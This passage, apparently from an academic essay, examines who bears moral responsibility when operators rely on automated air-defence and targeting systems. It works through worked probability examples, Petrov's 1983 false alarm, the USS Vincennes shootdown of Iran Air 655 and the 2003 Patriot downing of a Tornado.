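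Responsibility may be easier to assign in an army. Rooksby says in a footnote that her argument is most plausible for a group of equals who decide together how to do a job. In a military unit, however, a particular officer approves the system, another approves the rules for using it, and another decides how many people will sit at the consoles. Responsibility for these conditions can fall on whoever has the authority to change them. The operator then has a small share, mainly to learn what his training offers and to report what looks odd, and the people above him have a much larger share.

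Van den Hoven might not have disagreed. In his abstract, he assigns meta-task responsibility to IT professionals as well as users, and says he will explain what this implies for how people develop systems. In the later paper *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025) also look for a solution in the design of the niche.

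Rooksby's own suggestions are mostly about time. Few people spend all their working hours in a niche, so most can use the quieter hours to study the system and to report its oddities and any deadlines that are tighter than necessary. This would suit air-defence crews, who spend much of their time waiting. She wants employers to allow extra hours for such work and to train people better. She also suggests internal ombudsmen and anonymous complaints, which would help an operator whose superiors do not want to hear about a fault.

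### Drone operators and the "moral buffer"

The crew of an armed drone may be thousands of miles from the target, but they can watch it through a camera, so they often have more evidence about it than a SAGE officer ever had about an aircraft. Some ethicists have nevertheless argued that nobody can reasonably hold drone operators responsible for the people they kill. They hold that a person is responsible only for what he does voluntarily and knowingly. A drone operator kills from safety with controls like those of a computer game, which makes it easy for him to see the people on his screen as less than human. He may reach what the psychologist Albert Bandura called *moral disengagement*, in which he no longer feels the guilt that would normally hold him back. These ethicists conclude that he is not fully aware of the consequences of his actions, and so does not act knowingly.

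The conclusion does not follow. A man who gives no thought to the people he kills may still know that they are people. Someone acts knowingly, in the sense that matters for responsibility, if he knows what he can reasonably be expected to know, and a drone operator can be expected to know that he is killing people. Otherwise, the more callous an operator was, the less responsible he would be, and the same would be true of Weizenbaum's bomber pilot.

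The evidence for detachment is also mixed. Several reports on American Predator crews found physical and emotional fatigue and tension in their private lives. One operator described directing strikes for twelve hours and then, twenty minutes after leaving, discussing homework with his children over dinner. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that long surveillance in high definition often produces a kind of intimacy with the target instead of detachment. Being close to civilians does not guarantee respect for them either. In a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's Office, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines serving in Iraq agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 percent thought that troops should treat all civilians as insurgents.

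The argument is much stronger when it concerns what the operator can see. Military software can combine reports from many sources into one tidy picture faster than any person could. The operator does not know what went into the picture, how reliable it is or what the software left out, and he has no time to find out. He may care deeply about civilians and still not know whether there are any in the car. He is in an epistemic niche, and better moral feelings will not give him the information he lacks. Some people have proposed showing drone crews abstract symbols instead of camera images to reduce their stress, but this would also remove evidence that could show them they were about to make a mistake.

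The engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, uses the term *moral buffer* for a feature of a computer system that lets people distance themselves from what they do with it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has studied an "ethical governor" for the US Army, software that would block attacks forbidden by the laws of war. The governor might become a moral buffer, because when it lets an attack go ahead, the operator can tell himself that the machine made the decision.

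A buffer may change only how responsible an operator feels, but the feeling matters because a person who thinks the decision belongs to a machine has less reason to look for signs that the decision is wrong. In a niche, the operator may have no access to such signs. But an operator with ten minutes and a good camera might miss something he would have noticed if he had felt more responsible.

### Commanders who surrender their judgment

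Filler thinks that talk of lost responsibility gives military leaders an excuse. In his 2026 chapter, he attributes any gap in accountability to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not to the technology. When a commander treats an output as binding because it is fast and technically approved, "responsibility is not lost to technology; it is surrendered by leadership." Filler calls AI a potential "moral car wash" because layers of calculation and confidence scores can make violence feel authorised instead of chosen. This resembles Cummings's buffer, but Filler worries more about leaders, who can plead that they lacked knowledge and control and so let the blame fall on the operators below them.

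He wants commanders to exercise most of their control before the fighting, through testing, legal review and limits on what a system may do. They should know its weaknesses well enough to explain when it is reliable. His example is an algorithm that learned in cities to flag certain behaviour as hostile, when the same behaviour may be normal in the countryside. In that case the machine has worked as designed, and whoever relied on its certification without considering where it was being used is at fault.

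This contradicts van den Hoven less than it seems to. Van den Hoven's user has minutes and cannot look into the system, whereas Filler's commander has months and can. The commander is not in a niche when he authorises the system, but he may be putting his crews in one. The two accounts disagree about the crews. Filler compares trusting an algorithm without questioning it to ordering fire on the basis of an unverified report. That criticism is fair if the officer could have verified the report. If he could not, he had to choose between acting on it and doing nothing, and either choice could have been wrong.

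Filler also relies on the example of a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin when a negligent collision occurs. The US Navy relieves her of command. But this does not show that she is morally to blame, because a navy may have good practical reasons for a strict rule. Filler attributes such dismissals to leaders' failure to build organisations that act responsibly without constant supervision. That is close to meta-task responsibility, and it places the duty with someone who has the power to carry it out.

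Filler's demand for understanding is harder to meet when nobody fully understands the program. He accepts that commanders must not use a system they cannot reliably understand in the given setting, and that a simpler, more predictable system may be better. But he also says that a commander who prefers a slower, more predictable human process to a more precise but less proven AI system accepts civilian deaths that he could have avoided. These two claims are in tension. Until crews have used the less proven system in the conditions of the war, a commander can rarely be sure that it is more precise. Filler says that every option leaves something morally regrettable, which may be true but does not help the commander choose. He holds the commander responsible for either choice, including for errors that the crews could not have noticed.

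## Why departing from a system's output is a moral risk

When an identification officer holds fire because a track the system has labelled "hostile" looks to him like a late airliner, he is acting against the best evidence anyone has. If the aircraft turns out to be a bomber, his only defence is a feeling. Van den Hoven and his colleagues call this a moral risk and conclude that an operator who cannot check an output has to comply with it. That conclusion is too strong, because an operator can have good reasons to hold fire even if he cannot find a fault in the system.

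### The argument from missing reasons

Pozzi and van den Hoven (2023) make the argument about doctors in *Physicians’ Professional Role in Clinical Care*. One of their examples is intensive-care software that predicts whether a patient's circulation is about to fail. Such software is arguably the most advanced help a doctor can get, so she has a prima facie moral reason to follow it, one that holds unless something outweighs it. Only "solid independent grounds" could justify ignoring it. But she works in an epistemic niche, where she often has neither the time nor the means to find such grounds. If she departs from the recommendation without them, she is "taking a moral risk that cannot be justified then and there".

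*Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) traces the idea to van den Hoven's 1998 chapter. In a passage the paper quotes, van den Hoven describes a dependent user as someone who has to explain what she did "wholly in terms of the system" and may have no "system independent reasons" to give. A user without such reasons can defend following the output by citing the system, but she cannot defend departing from it, because the only explanation available to her supports the opposite decision.

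In their 2025 paper, Pozzi and colleagues go beyond a moral reason to follow the system and argue that there is a moral obligation to comply with it. They don't welcome this obligation, and they call the dependence behind it harmful. If their argument is sound, it should apply even more strongly to a missile crew, who may have less time than a doctor and more lives at stake.

The words "then and there" limit the argument more than they seem to. An officer may be unable to defend his decision on the spot but able to defend it the next day, when someone can replay the radar recording. He may also have a reason that he cannot state. If he is experienced, a review of his past judgments might show that he is usually right when a track looks wrong to him. He still takes a risk when he holds fire, but others can check whether the risk was reasonable.

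Sometimes the user also has independent evidence and disregards it. Pozzi and van den Hoven mention software that predicts whether patients will misuse opioids. Doctors often trust it more than the patient's own account. An air-defence officer makes the same mistake by ignoring a pilot on the radio because the computer has already labelled the aircraft.

A more basic difficulty is that Pozzi and van den Hoven ask what grounds a user has for thinking an output false, whereas an operator has to justify an act. The reasons for an act include how much harm each possible mistake would do and how often such outputs are false. The operator can know both without looking inside the system.

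### Who gets the blame

According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, many philosophers excuse a person who lacked control over an act or did not understand it well enough, unless he was reckless or negligent. An operator who acts on a false output usually has the excuse of ignorance, while an operator who overrides a true one has a harder time claiming it, because the system had told him the truth. The blame in the four possible outcomes is therefore likely to fall roughly as follows:

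| | The output is true | The output is false |
|---|---|---|
| The operator follows it | No blame and little credit, since he did what anyone would have done | Usually an excuse, because he acted on the best evidence he had; a weaker one if he overlooked a warning sign |
| The operator departs from it | Heavy blame, because he caused harm against the best evidence and cannot show why | Credit, if anyone finds out, though he may still have to explain why he broke procedure |

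This is a guess about how people react, and people may be wrong to react this way. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp make a similar guess about hiring managers who receive an automated score for each job interview and have no time to watch the recordings. They think these managers attract less blame for following bad advice, and that disagreeing with a system that has a good record is hard to defend later.

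An officer who correctly departs from a system's output may get no credit for it. If he holds fire on an airliner that the system mislabeled, the plane lands and somebody may notice the error. But if he declines to bomb a house that the system wrongly recommended, nothing happens, so nobody has a reason to investigate, and his superiors may see only that he approves fewer targets than his colleagues.

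Unequal blame can lead to bad decisions even when everyone involved understands the odds. Suppose an officer expects ten times as much blame for wrongly holding fire as for wrongly firing on a "hostile" label. If he minimizes his expected blame, he will hold fire only when the chance that the label is false exceeds 10/11, or about 91 percent. He would therefore fire at an aircraft he thought had an 80 percent chance of being an airliner. An officer need not be unusually selfish to reason this way, since most people consider how they will explain their decisions at an inquiry.

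An operator who follows a system's output should have to justify that choice more than the table suggests. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that responsible users of computational systems must be able to justify believing the results as well as disbelieving them. This seems right for weapons, because an operator can kill innocent people by following an output as easily as by departing from it. "The computer labelled it hostile" is a good defence only if the operator had reason to trust the label in the conditions he was facing.

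Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe an even higher standard, popular among philosophers, that people should base their actions only on what they know. Nobody can know something false, so an operator who fires because of a false label has violated this norm. He may still be blameless, like someone who goes to the fridge for milk that a thief has taken. If applied strictly, the norm would leave an officer unable to decide what to do whenever he and the system disagreed, because he would not know whether the aircraft was hostile or civilian. But he may know how often such labels are false, and he can act on that.

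### What an officer's doubt is worth

Suppose that a system classifies 95 percent of aircraft correctly and an officer, judging for himself, classifies 80 percent correctly. Hostile and civilian aircraft are equally common, each judge is as good with one as with the other, and the officer is no more likely to be wrong when the system is wrong. The two can disagree in two ways:

system right, officer wrong: 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19

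system wrong, officer right: 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04

The officer and the system disagree about 23 percent of the time. When they do, the system is right in about 83 percent of cases (0.19 / 0.23). An officer who only wanted to classify as many aircraft as possible correctly should therefore defer to the system every time, and to this extent van den Hoven and his colleagues are right.

However, the officer has to decide whether to fire, and the two possible mistakes may do very different amounts of harm. Suppose the system labels an aircraft hostile and he thinks it is civilian. If he fires, there is a 17 percent chance that he kills innocent people. If he holds fire, there is an 83 percent chance that he lets an attacker through. Holding fire does less expected harm whenever

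harm of a wrongful killing > 4.75 × harm of a missed attacker.

He can therefore believe that the aircraft is probably hostile and still be right to hold fire.

Whether the harms differ that much depends on the situation. An attacker might kill 80 sailors if it hit their ship, but if the ship's guns would stop three out of four such attackers, the expected loss from letting one past is 20 lives. Shooting down an airliner with 200 people on board would kill ten times as many, so the officer should hold fire. If the attacker may be carrying a nuclear bomb to Boston, holding fire could be far worse than shooting down an airliner. Many people also think killing a civilian is worse than failing to stop an enemy from killing one, which would make a wrongful killing worse still. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions similarly requires armed forces to treat a person as a civilian in case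 of doubt, although governments disagree about how much doubt is enough.

The officer's opinion makes a considerable difference even though he is much less accurate than the system. If he had no opinion, the odds in favour of a "hostile" label would be 19 to 1. His disagreement cuts them by a factor of four.

This depends on the officer's opinion being independent. If he bases it on the same display, he may make the same errors as the system, and his objections will then tend to come when the system is right. But an officer who rarely objects can be worth listening to when he does. Suppose 95 percent of the system's labels are true, and he objects to 2 percent of the true labels and 40 percent of the false ones. He misses most of the system's errors, but when he objects, the odds that the label is true are 0.95 × 0.02 to 0.05 × 0.40, which is 0.019 to 0.020, or almost even. His overall accuracy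 matters less than how often he objects to true labels compared with false ones.

### When hardly any aircraft are hostile

Equal numbers of hostile and civilian aircraft would be unusual almost anywhere outside a major air battle. Suppose instead that 1 in 100 is hostile, and that the system still recognises 95 percent of attackers and 95 percent of civilians. Out of 10,000 aircraft, 100 are attackers, and the system labels 95 of them hostile. The other 9,900 are civilians, and it wrongly labels 495 of them hostile too. The chance that a "hostile" label is true is therefore

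95 / (95 + 495) = 0.16,

or about 16 percent. The system is still right about 95 percent of all aircraft, so its manufacturer could truthfully advertise that figure. (A sign reading "civilian" would be right 99 percent of the time.)

If the officer from the first example gives his own opinion, the chance that an aircraft with a "hostile" label really is hostile changes as follows:

| | He has no opinion | He thinks it is civilian | He thinks it is hostile |
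|---|---|---|---|
| 1 aircraft in 2 is hostile | 95% | 83% | 99% |
| 1 aircraft in 100 is hostile | 16% | 5% | 43% |

When attackers are rare, the aircraft is more likely to be civilian even if the officer and the system agree that it is hostile. If he has only the label to go on, he should hold fire unless a missed attacker would do more than five times as much harm as a wrongful killing. This is true even if he has noticed nothing odd about the track and the system has worked exactly as its makers described.

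By the same figures, if the system labels an aircraft civilian and the officer thinks it is hostile, he has only about a 1 in 470 chance of being right. In peacetime, then, an operator can often justify holding fire against the system's advice but can almost never justify firing against it. Pozzi and van den Hoven don't distinguish between these two cases in their argument.

The rate of false labels can also vary with conditions. The invented identification rules labelled about 1 in 10,000 airliners as hostile in fair weather and 1 in 20 in storms. If the program also recognised 95 percent of attackers, and 1 aircraft in 100 was an attacker, the same "hostile" label on the officer's screen would be right 99 percent of the time in fair weather and 16 percent of the time in a storm.

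Philosophers disagree about whether our confidence in an algorithm should depend only on how often it errs. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) responds to Humphreys's argument that radical, egregious errors should lower that confidence however rare they are. An officer can account for the harm an error would do without settling this, because he weighs the harm separately from the error's probability. But Humphreys has a point if a bizarre error suggests that the program has been responding to the wrong thing. A program that labels a parked airliner a fighter in flight may also fail in other situations that nobody has tested.

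### What the officer has to be able to show

To justify departing from the system's output, the officer needs to know roughly how common attackers are in that place on that day. He also needs to know how often the system labels civilians hostile in the present conditions, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show. For his own opinion to count, he needs some record of how often he was right when he and the system disagreed. He also has to know what he could do instead of firing, such as sending a fighter to look, and what would happen if he were wrong.

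He does not need to show that the label is false. He can say that most such labels are false in storms, that another ship could still stop the aircraft, and that there may be 200 people on board. These are system-independent reasons in van den Hoven's sense because other people can examine them without relying on the system's output about this aircraft, even though some of them are facts about the system.

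The officer can't gather these figures in two minutes, so someone has to work them out beforehand. A commander can then turn them into a simple rule, for example that in a storm a "hostile" label alone is never enough to fire. The officer's unrecorded skill is harder to turn into evidence. During quiet periods, he could enter his own judgment before the computer shows him its label, and his unit could compare both with what the aircraft turned out to be. After some months, the unit would know how often his doubts were right.

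The number of attackers is itself a guess, especially at the start of a war, and a nervous or reluctant officer could pick whichever figure suits him. That is a good reason to agree on a range of figures in advance, but not a reason to obey the label. Someone who assumes that a "hostile" label is 95 percent certain to be true is also guessing that half of all aircraft are hostile.

### Stanislav Petrov's five minutes

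On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the command centre for the satellites that watched for American missile launches. An alarm sounded, and the system reported that five intercontinental missiles were on their way. According to Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, the message changed from "Launch" to "Missile strike", and the system gave the information its highest level of certainty. A missile might arrive in 25 minutes. About five minutes after the alarm, Petrov reported it to his superiors as a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds.

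Petrov could not inspect the satellites' calculations. Ground radar had detected nothing, but this was weak evidence, because radar could not have seen the missiles in the first few minutes. He later gave two reasons for doubting the warning. He thought a country starting a nuclear war would not do it with five missiles, and he distrusted the system. He admitted that he had never been certain.

His reason about the five missiles was stronger than it may sound. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system gave a false alarm at its highest level on 1 day in 1,000, that the chance of a real attack on any day was 1 in 100,000, and that the system would detect 95 percent of real attacks. Given an alarm, a real attack would then be about 105 times less likely than a false alarm. Suppose also that only 1 first strike in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but that half of all false alarms would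 show so few. Given an alarm showing so few missiles, a real attack would be more than 5,000 times less likely than a false alarm.

Someone else in the bunker might reasonably have thought war was much more likely. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with the United States were very bad. If the chance of an attack on any day was 1 in 1,000, an attack and a malfunction were almost equally likely explanations for the alarm. Accounting for the small number of missiles would still lower the chance of an attack to about 2 percent. Petrov didn't need a precise estimate of the chance of war, because the small number of missiles was such strong evidence against a first strike.

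A 2 percent chance of nuclear attack is still terrifying, but waiting was less risky for him than for an air-defence officer with a bomber overhead. If the missiles were real, the radars would detect them within minutes, and somebody could still tell the leadership. If he reported an attack and his superiors believed him, he might not be able to retract the report. His job was to report what was happening, not to launch anything, which probably made it easier to err on the side of caution.

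Petrov's treatment fits the table fairly well. He said in later interviews that a general first praised him and promised a reward, and that he then got a reprimand for failing to fill in the duty log during the alarm. He never received the reward, and he believed that honouring him would have meant punishing the people responsible for the faulty system. The army moved him to a less sensitive post, and he retired early, although he denied being forced out. Public admiration came only after the incident became known in the 1990s.

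People remember Petrov because he was right, but an officer with similar reasons can be wrong. On the morning of 7 December 1941, radar operators in Hawaii reported a large formation of aircraft approaching from the north. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who was expecting a flight of American bombers, told them not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese and on their way to Pearl Harbor. Like Petrov, Tyler dismissed a warning because another explanation seemed more likely, and his explanation was plausible. The Army did not punish him, partly because it had given him almost no training for the job. So even the worst outcome in the table may not end an officer's career if others can see why he decided as he did.

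### Designing in reasons to doubt

Petrov had to find his own reasons for doubt. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose that designers build such reasons into the system as *defeaters*, meaning information that weakens the justification for believing a claim. As McGrath explains in *Undercutting Defeat*, the original ground for the belief remains but justifies it less well or not at all. For example, the screen can still show the word "hostile" after a defeater has weakened or removed the officer's justification for believing it.

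A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the output itself is false. An *undercutting* defeater is evidence that the output is a poor guide in this case, whether or not it happens to be true. Petrov's point about five missiles was rebutting and his distrust of the system was undercutting. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give formal definitions by Kotzen. If H is the claim, E the evidence for it and D the defeater, then D rebuts when

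p(H | E and D) < p(H | E) and p(H | D) < p(H).

The defeater D undercuts when it lowers the degree to which E supports H. Kotzen prefers to measure this support, with K as the background knowledge, by

log [ p(E | H and K) / p(E | not-H and K) ].

In the storm example, E is the label and H is the claim that the aircraft is hostile. In fair weather the ratio inside the brackets is 0.95 to 0.0001, or 9,500, and its base-10 logarithm is about 4. In a storm the ratio is 0.95 to 0.05, or 19, and the logarithm is about 1.3. A weather warning on the console would therefore be a strong undercutting defeater. It would not be evidence that the aircraft is civilian, and the officer would have to rely on what he knew about how common attackers were.

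A flight schedule can provide a rebutting defeater. Suppose attackers and civilians are equally common, and an aircraft labeled "hostile" has a 95 percent chance of being hostile. The officer then sees that an airliner is due on this route at this minute. If 60 percent of airliners but only 2 percent of attackers appear where and when an airliner is due, the chance that the aircraft is hostile drops from 95 to 39 percent.

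Buijsman and Veluwenkamp illustrate both kinds of defeater with the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. An operator had forgotten to reset the range of the identification equipment, so it picked up a military aircraft on the ground at an Iranian base. He attributed the signal to the airliner. A message that nobody had reset the range would have been an undercutting defeater. The log of commercial flights was a rebutting defeater, and so was the aircraft's climb, because an attacker would have been descending.

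To find suitable defeaters, they recommend an existing engineering method in which a design team lists the ways a product could fail, how likely and how serious each failure is, and what could prevent it. For an identification system, the team would ask what might make it label an airliner hostile. The program may be inaccurate, in which case it can display lower confidence for doubtful tracks. Aircraft in a new war may behave differently from those in the training data, and the program can then flag a track unlike any of them. This warning matters because, in a study they cite by Chiang and Yin, untrained users seemed to rely more on an algorithm when the data had changed in this way. The program may also lack important information, such as the weather. Accidental correlations in the training data are the hardest to catch because the designers may not know about them either.

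An explanation of how the system reached its output can't replace such evidence. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give the example of an algorithm that flips a coin, which a user can understand completely without learning whether its answer is true. They acknowledge that a user who turns to outside evidence then depends on that evidence instead. An officer who reads a flight schedule cannot check the schedule, and an enemy who knows that crews consult it can fly an airline's route at the airline's usual time. Warnings about the crew's own equipment are harder for an enemy to fake. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also mention "confirmers", which tell the user that a search for problems found none. Confirmers could speed up sound decisions, but in the storm example the testers had never discovered the problem, so the officer would have received a reassuring message about a label that was probably false.

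Defeaters also redistribute blame. An officer who holds fire can cite the warning on his screen as the evidence that van den Hoven thought he would lack, while an officer who fires despite the warning loses much of his excuse. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp think that a user does wrong if he wilfully ignores conflicting information, but not if he was unaware of it. A manufacturer or commander could abuse this by attaching a warning to every output, so that a crew that acted on any output would have ignored one. A warning that appears equally often with true and false labels gives the crew no information, and an inquiry should not count it against them.

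### How much the available time allows

The Vincennes already had some of the defeaters it needed. An operator checked the flight log in a dark room while the ship was turning sharply enough to throw documents around, and the area's four time zones confused him. The altitude was on a screen far from the one that showed the flight path. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp blame the operators, arguing that the information was readily available, but they also say that it was too difficult to get in practice. It's hard to see how both can be true. If a crew has only a few minutes, a defeater has to appear next to the label without anyone asking for it, and the crew must already know what to do when they see it.

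When there is more time, an operator can contest an output and have someone else review it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that the people a decision affects should be able to add facts the system has missed. For example, a job seeker who has learned to program could say so if the system counted only degrees. In air defence, the nearest equivalent is the pilot's chance to answer a radio challenge. A person on a list of recommended bombing targets does not know the list exists, so the operator is usually the only one who can object for him.

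An army could let the operator record an objection with a short reason and send the case to a second officer, who would have to answer before any strike. The operator would only have to say what worried him, not prove the system wrong, and the record would protect him if he later had to explain the delay. A crew with two minutes to stop a missile would not have time for this. But if the target is a building that will still be there the next morning, the army has usually set the deadline itself and can allow time for an objection.

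## What inquiries found when air-defence crews relied on their systems

The Vincennes, one of the most advanced air-defence ships in the world, destroyed an airliner that it had tracked since take-off. Its combat system, Aegis, correctly recorded the airliner's climb throughout, but members of the crew reported that the aircraft was diving, so this was not a simple case of a crew trusting a computer too much. When an American Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado in 2003, by contrast, the computer was wrong and the crew acted on what it displayed.

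### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

Rear Admiral William Fogarty reported the Navy inquiry's findings in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The Navy sent the ship's data tapes to a laboratory in Virginia, where analysts recovered Aegis's second-by-second record of the aircraft and which buttons most operators had pressed. They could not recover what the captain and his chief air-defence adviser did at their consoles.

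Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield, at 06:47 Greenwich time on 3 July 1988, 27 minutes late. The Vincennes was already firing at Iranian gunboats. Under standing guidance, American ships were to label every aircraft coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner had that label before anyone on the Vincennes had assessed it.

Its transponder responded to radio challenges in Mode III, which all aircraft can use. Military aircraft can also respond in Mode II. The table compares the tapes with what the crew said at the time or remembered afterwards.

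| Time | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet, answering in Mode III | "Unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, Mode III only | The identification supervisor announces a Mode II reply and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The operator of the large display recalls 8,000 feet and descending |
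| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | One operator recalls a descent between 25 and 20 miles |
| 06:53 | 15 miles, about 11,000 feet | An air controller recalls 7,700 feet; reports of a descent reach the captain |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots | The identification supervisor recalls 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots |

Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. The first of two missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later, at 13,500 feet.

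The crew had made two separate mistakes, the first of which was about the F-14. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp noted that the identification supervisor had forgotten to reset the range of his identification indicator. The range did not follow the aircraft he had selected, so it stayed on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, on a morning when the atmosphere was carrying radio signals unusually far. The reply he saw was probably genuine, and its code was one that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor, not Aegis, attached that reply to the airliner's track.

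Another operator then typed "F-14" beside the track on one of the large screens in front of the captain. The label came from one man's mistake about a signal, but to everyone else in the room it looked like system output because it appeared in the same display as the radar data. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of US Central Command, wrote that entering it in the system had made it a "positive, authoritative identification".

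The altitude mistake is harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, called out over an internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, although the altitude on his console was rising. Three other crew members supported him, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they had all reached this conclusion independently. The ship's radio warnings to the aircraft gave successive altitudes of 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, so somebody was reading the consoles correctly.

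Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have read out ranges that others took for altitudes, or confused the two figures himself. Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts information that does not fit. In *The Fog of War*, the Navy's chief historian, Cox (2018), blames a change of track number. Aegis first called the airliner 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from the frigate USS Sides. According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474 and received a correct answer about an American jet descending towards its carrier.

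Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up of tracks because no two aircraft shared the number 4131, but somebody could still have looked up the airliner's old number, 4474. The tapes show that an operator called up 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when it belonged to a friendly aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, though it never went much faster than 385. The similar speeds suggest a mix-up, but a five-second look can hardly explain repeated reports of a descent. The figure of 7,800 feet probably has a different origin, since the airliner passed through that altitude about half a minute after the missile hit it, as it fell into the sea.

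### Relying on colleagues instead of consoles

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He added that if Rogers had relied only on its data for tactical information, he might not have fired the missiles that killed 290 people.

Rogers depended on his crew instead. He seldom read altitudes from his own console because he thought his operators were better trained to do it. His adviser could have read the altitude from the console in front of him, but told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Hardwig had written that chains of trust like this one must end with someone who has the evidence. On the Vincennes, that person reported the opposite of what his console displayed.

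Crowe defended the two officers, writing that a crew works as a unit and nobody can check every report in the middle of a battle. This defence is more convincing for Rogers, who was directing a gunfight and had to decide within about 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, than for his adviser, who needed only to look at the figure in front of him. Crist took the same view and criticised an officer for passing the reports on as facts without checking his own display.

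One officer questioned the shared picture, jumping up at 06:51 to tell Rogers and the adviser that the aircraft was possibly commercial. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. Rogers also held his fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles, the distance at which he had said he would shoot, partly because it was not emitting the radar signals that a fighter might. The officer was right, but the ship's procedures did not require anyone to answer his doubt before firing.

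Much of the trouble had technical and organisational causes. The large screens could not show live altitudes or whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To get better advice, Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer into the adviser's seat, where the officer also had to handle the radio link to headquarters. The post of anti-air warfare coordinator went to someone with much less experience, so Rogers lost the person most likely to check the advice he received. The tapes show the coordinator pressing the wrong buttons in the last two minutes, while a missile operator asked more than 20 times for a radar to guide the missiles. The petty officer who reported the descent thought the coordinator was weak and in effect took over from him.

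### What the other ships knew

In a more damaging version of the story, crews on nearby ships recognised the airliner but kept quiet because the Vincennes had better equipment. According to Cox, Commander David Carlson of the Sides, which was about 18 miles away, saw the aircraft climbing steadily without any of an F-14's electronic signals and concluded that it was civilian. In Cox's account, Carlson assumed that Aegis would give Rogers a better picture than his own and did not pass on his assessment.

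The evidence from 1988 supports part of this. Two men on the Sides told the inquiry that they had identified the regular flight to the Gulf states, which crews called a "HAJ" flight, and reported it to the officer in charge of the ship's weapons. The officer did not remember hearing this. Another witness recalled yelling in the Sides's operations room about a commercial aircraft. But the captain of the Sides said only that he had judged the aircraft not to be a threat. His reasons included how far from his ship it would pass and an F-14's limited ability to attack ships, which would have applied even if the aircraft had been an F-14.

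Cox also writes of "commanding officers" on other ships who had evaluated the contact correctly. But the Elmer Montgomery, the other American warship with the Vincennes, never had the airliner on its radar, so the account concerns only one nearby ship, the Sides. The claim that the captain of the Sides deferred to Aegis comes from a history written thirty years later. He might have had another reason for saying nothing, since a squadron commander had put the Sides under Rogers's tactical control a few minutes earlier.

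The Vincennes had excellent data on the airliner. If Carlson did reason as Cox describes, he was right about the ship's equipment but wrong to assume that its crew was using the data.

The decision at the task force headquarters in Bahrain is better evidence of deference to a reputation. Rogers told the commander there that he intended to shoot down an F-14, and the commander agreed, provided that the ship warned the aircraft first. Headquarters had no usable live data from the ships and could not check the identification. Fogarty lists confidence in Rogers and in the capability of Aegis among the commander's reasons for agreeing. The commander was relying on the reputation of Aegis for an identification that the system had not made. Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to.

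### Blame and repairs after the Vincennes

Crowe's first public account was as wrong as the crew's reports. He said that the aircraft was diving, at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares his account with the inquiry's. When some of Fogarty's findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that they cleared Aegis and blamed the sailors. That verdict was right about the altitude, but it excused the people who had designed the displays and arranged the watch.

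Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible, for starting the surface fight and letting an airliner fly into it. Crist had reported an administrative censure of one person, whose name is redacted. In a memorandum printed with the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci ordered him to withdraw it. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identifies a Commander Lustig as the officer investigators faulted for not verifying what he told the captain. Rogers received a medal at the end of his tour.

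Rogers's superiors excused him because he had acted on false information, and they were almost as lenient towards the people who could have known better. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens, find a way to make the identification indicator follow the selected aircraft, and include mock airliners in missile exercises. Crist ordered a correction to the guidance that had treated every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy. Carlucci promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

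### A Tornado with the wrong symbol

Shortly before midnight Greenwich time on 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. A US Army Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the second Tornado began its descent, the battery's computer displayed it to the Patriot crew as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters) heading straight for them. The Patriot crew challenged it by radio, got no reply and fired. Both men in the Tornado died instantly.

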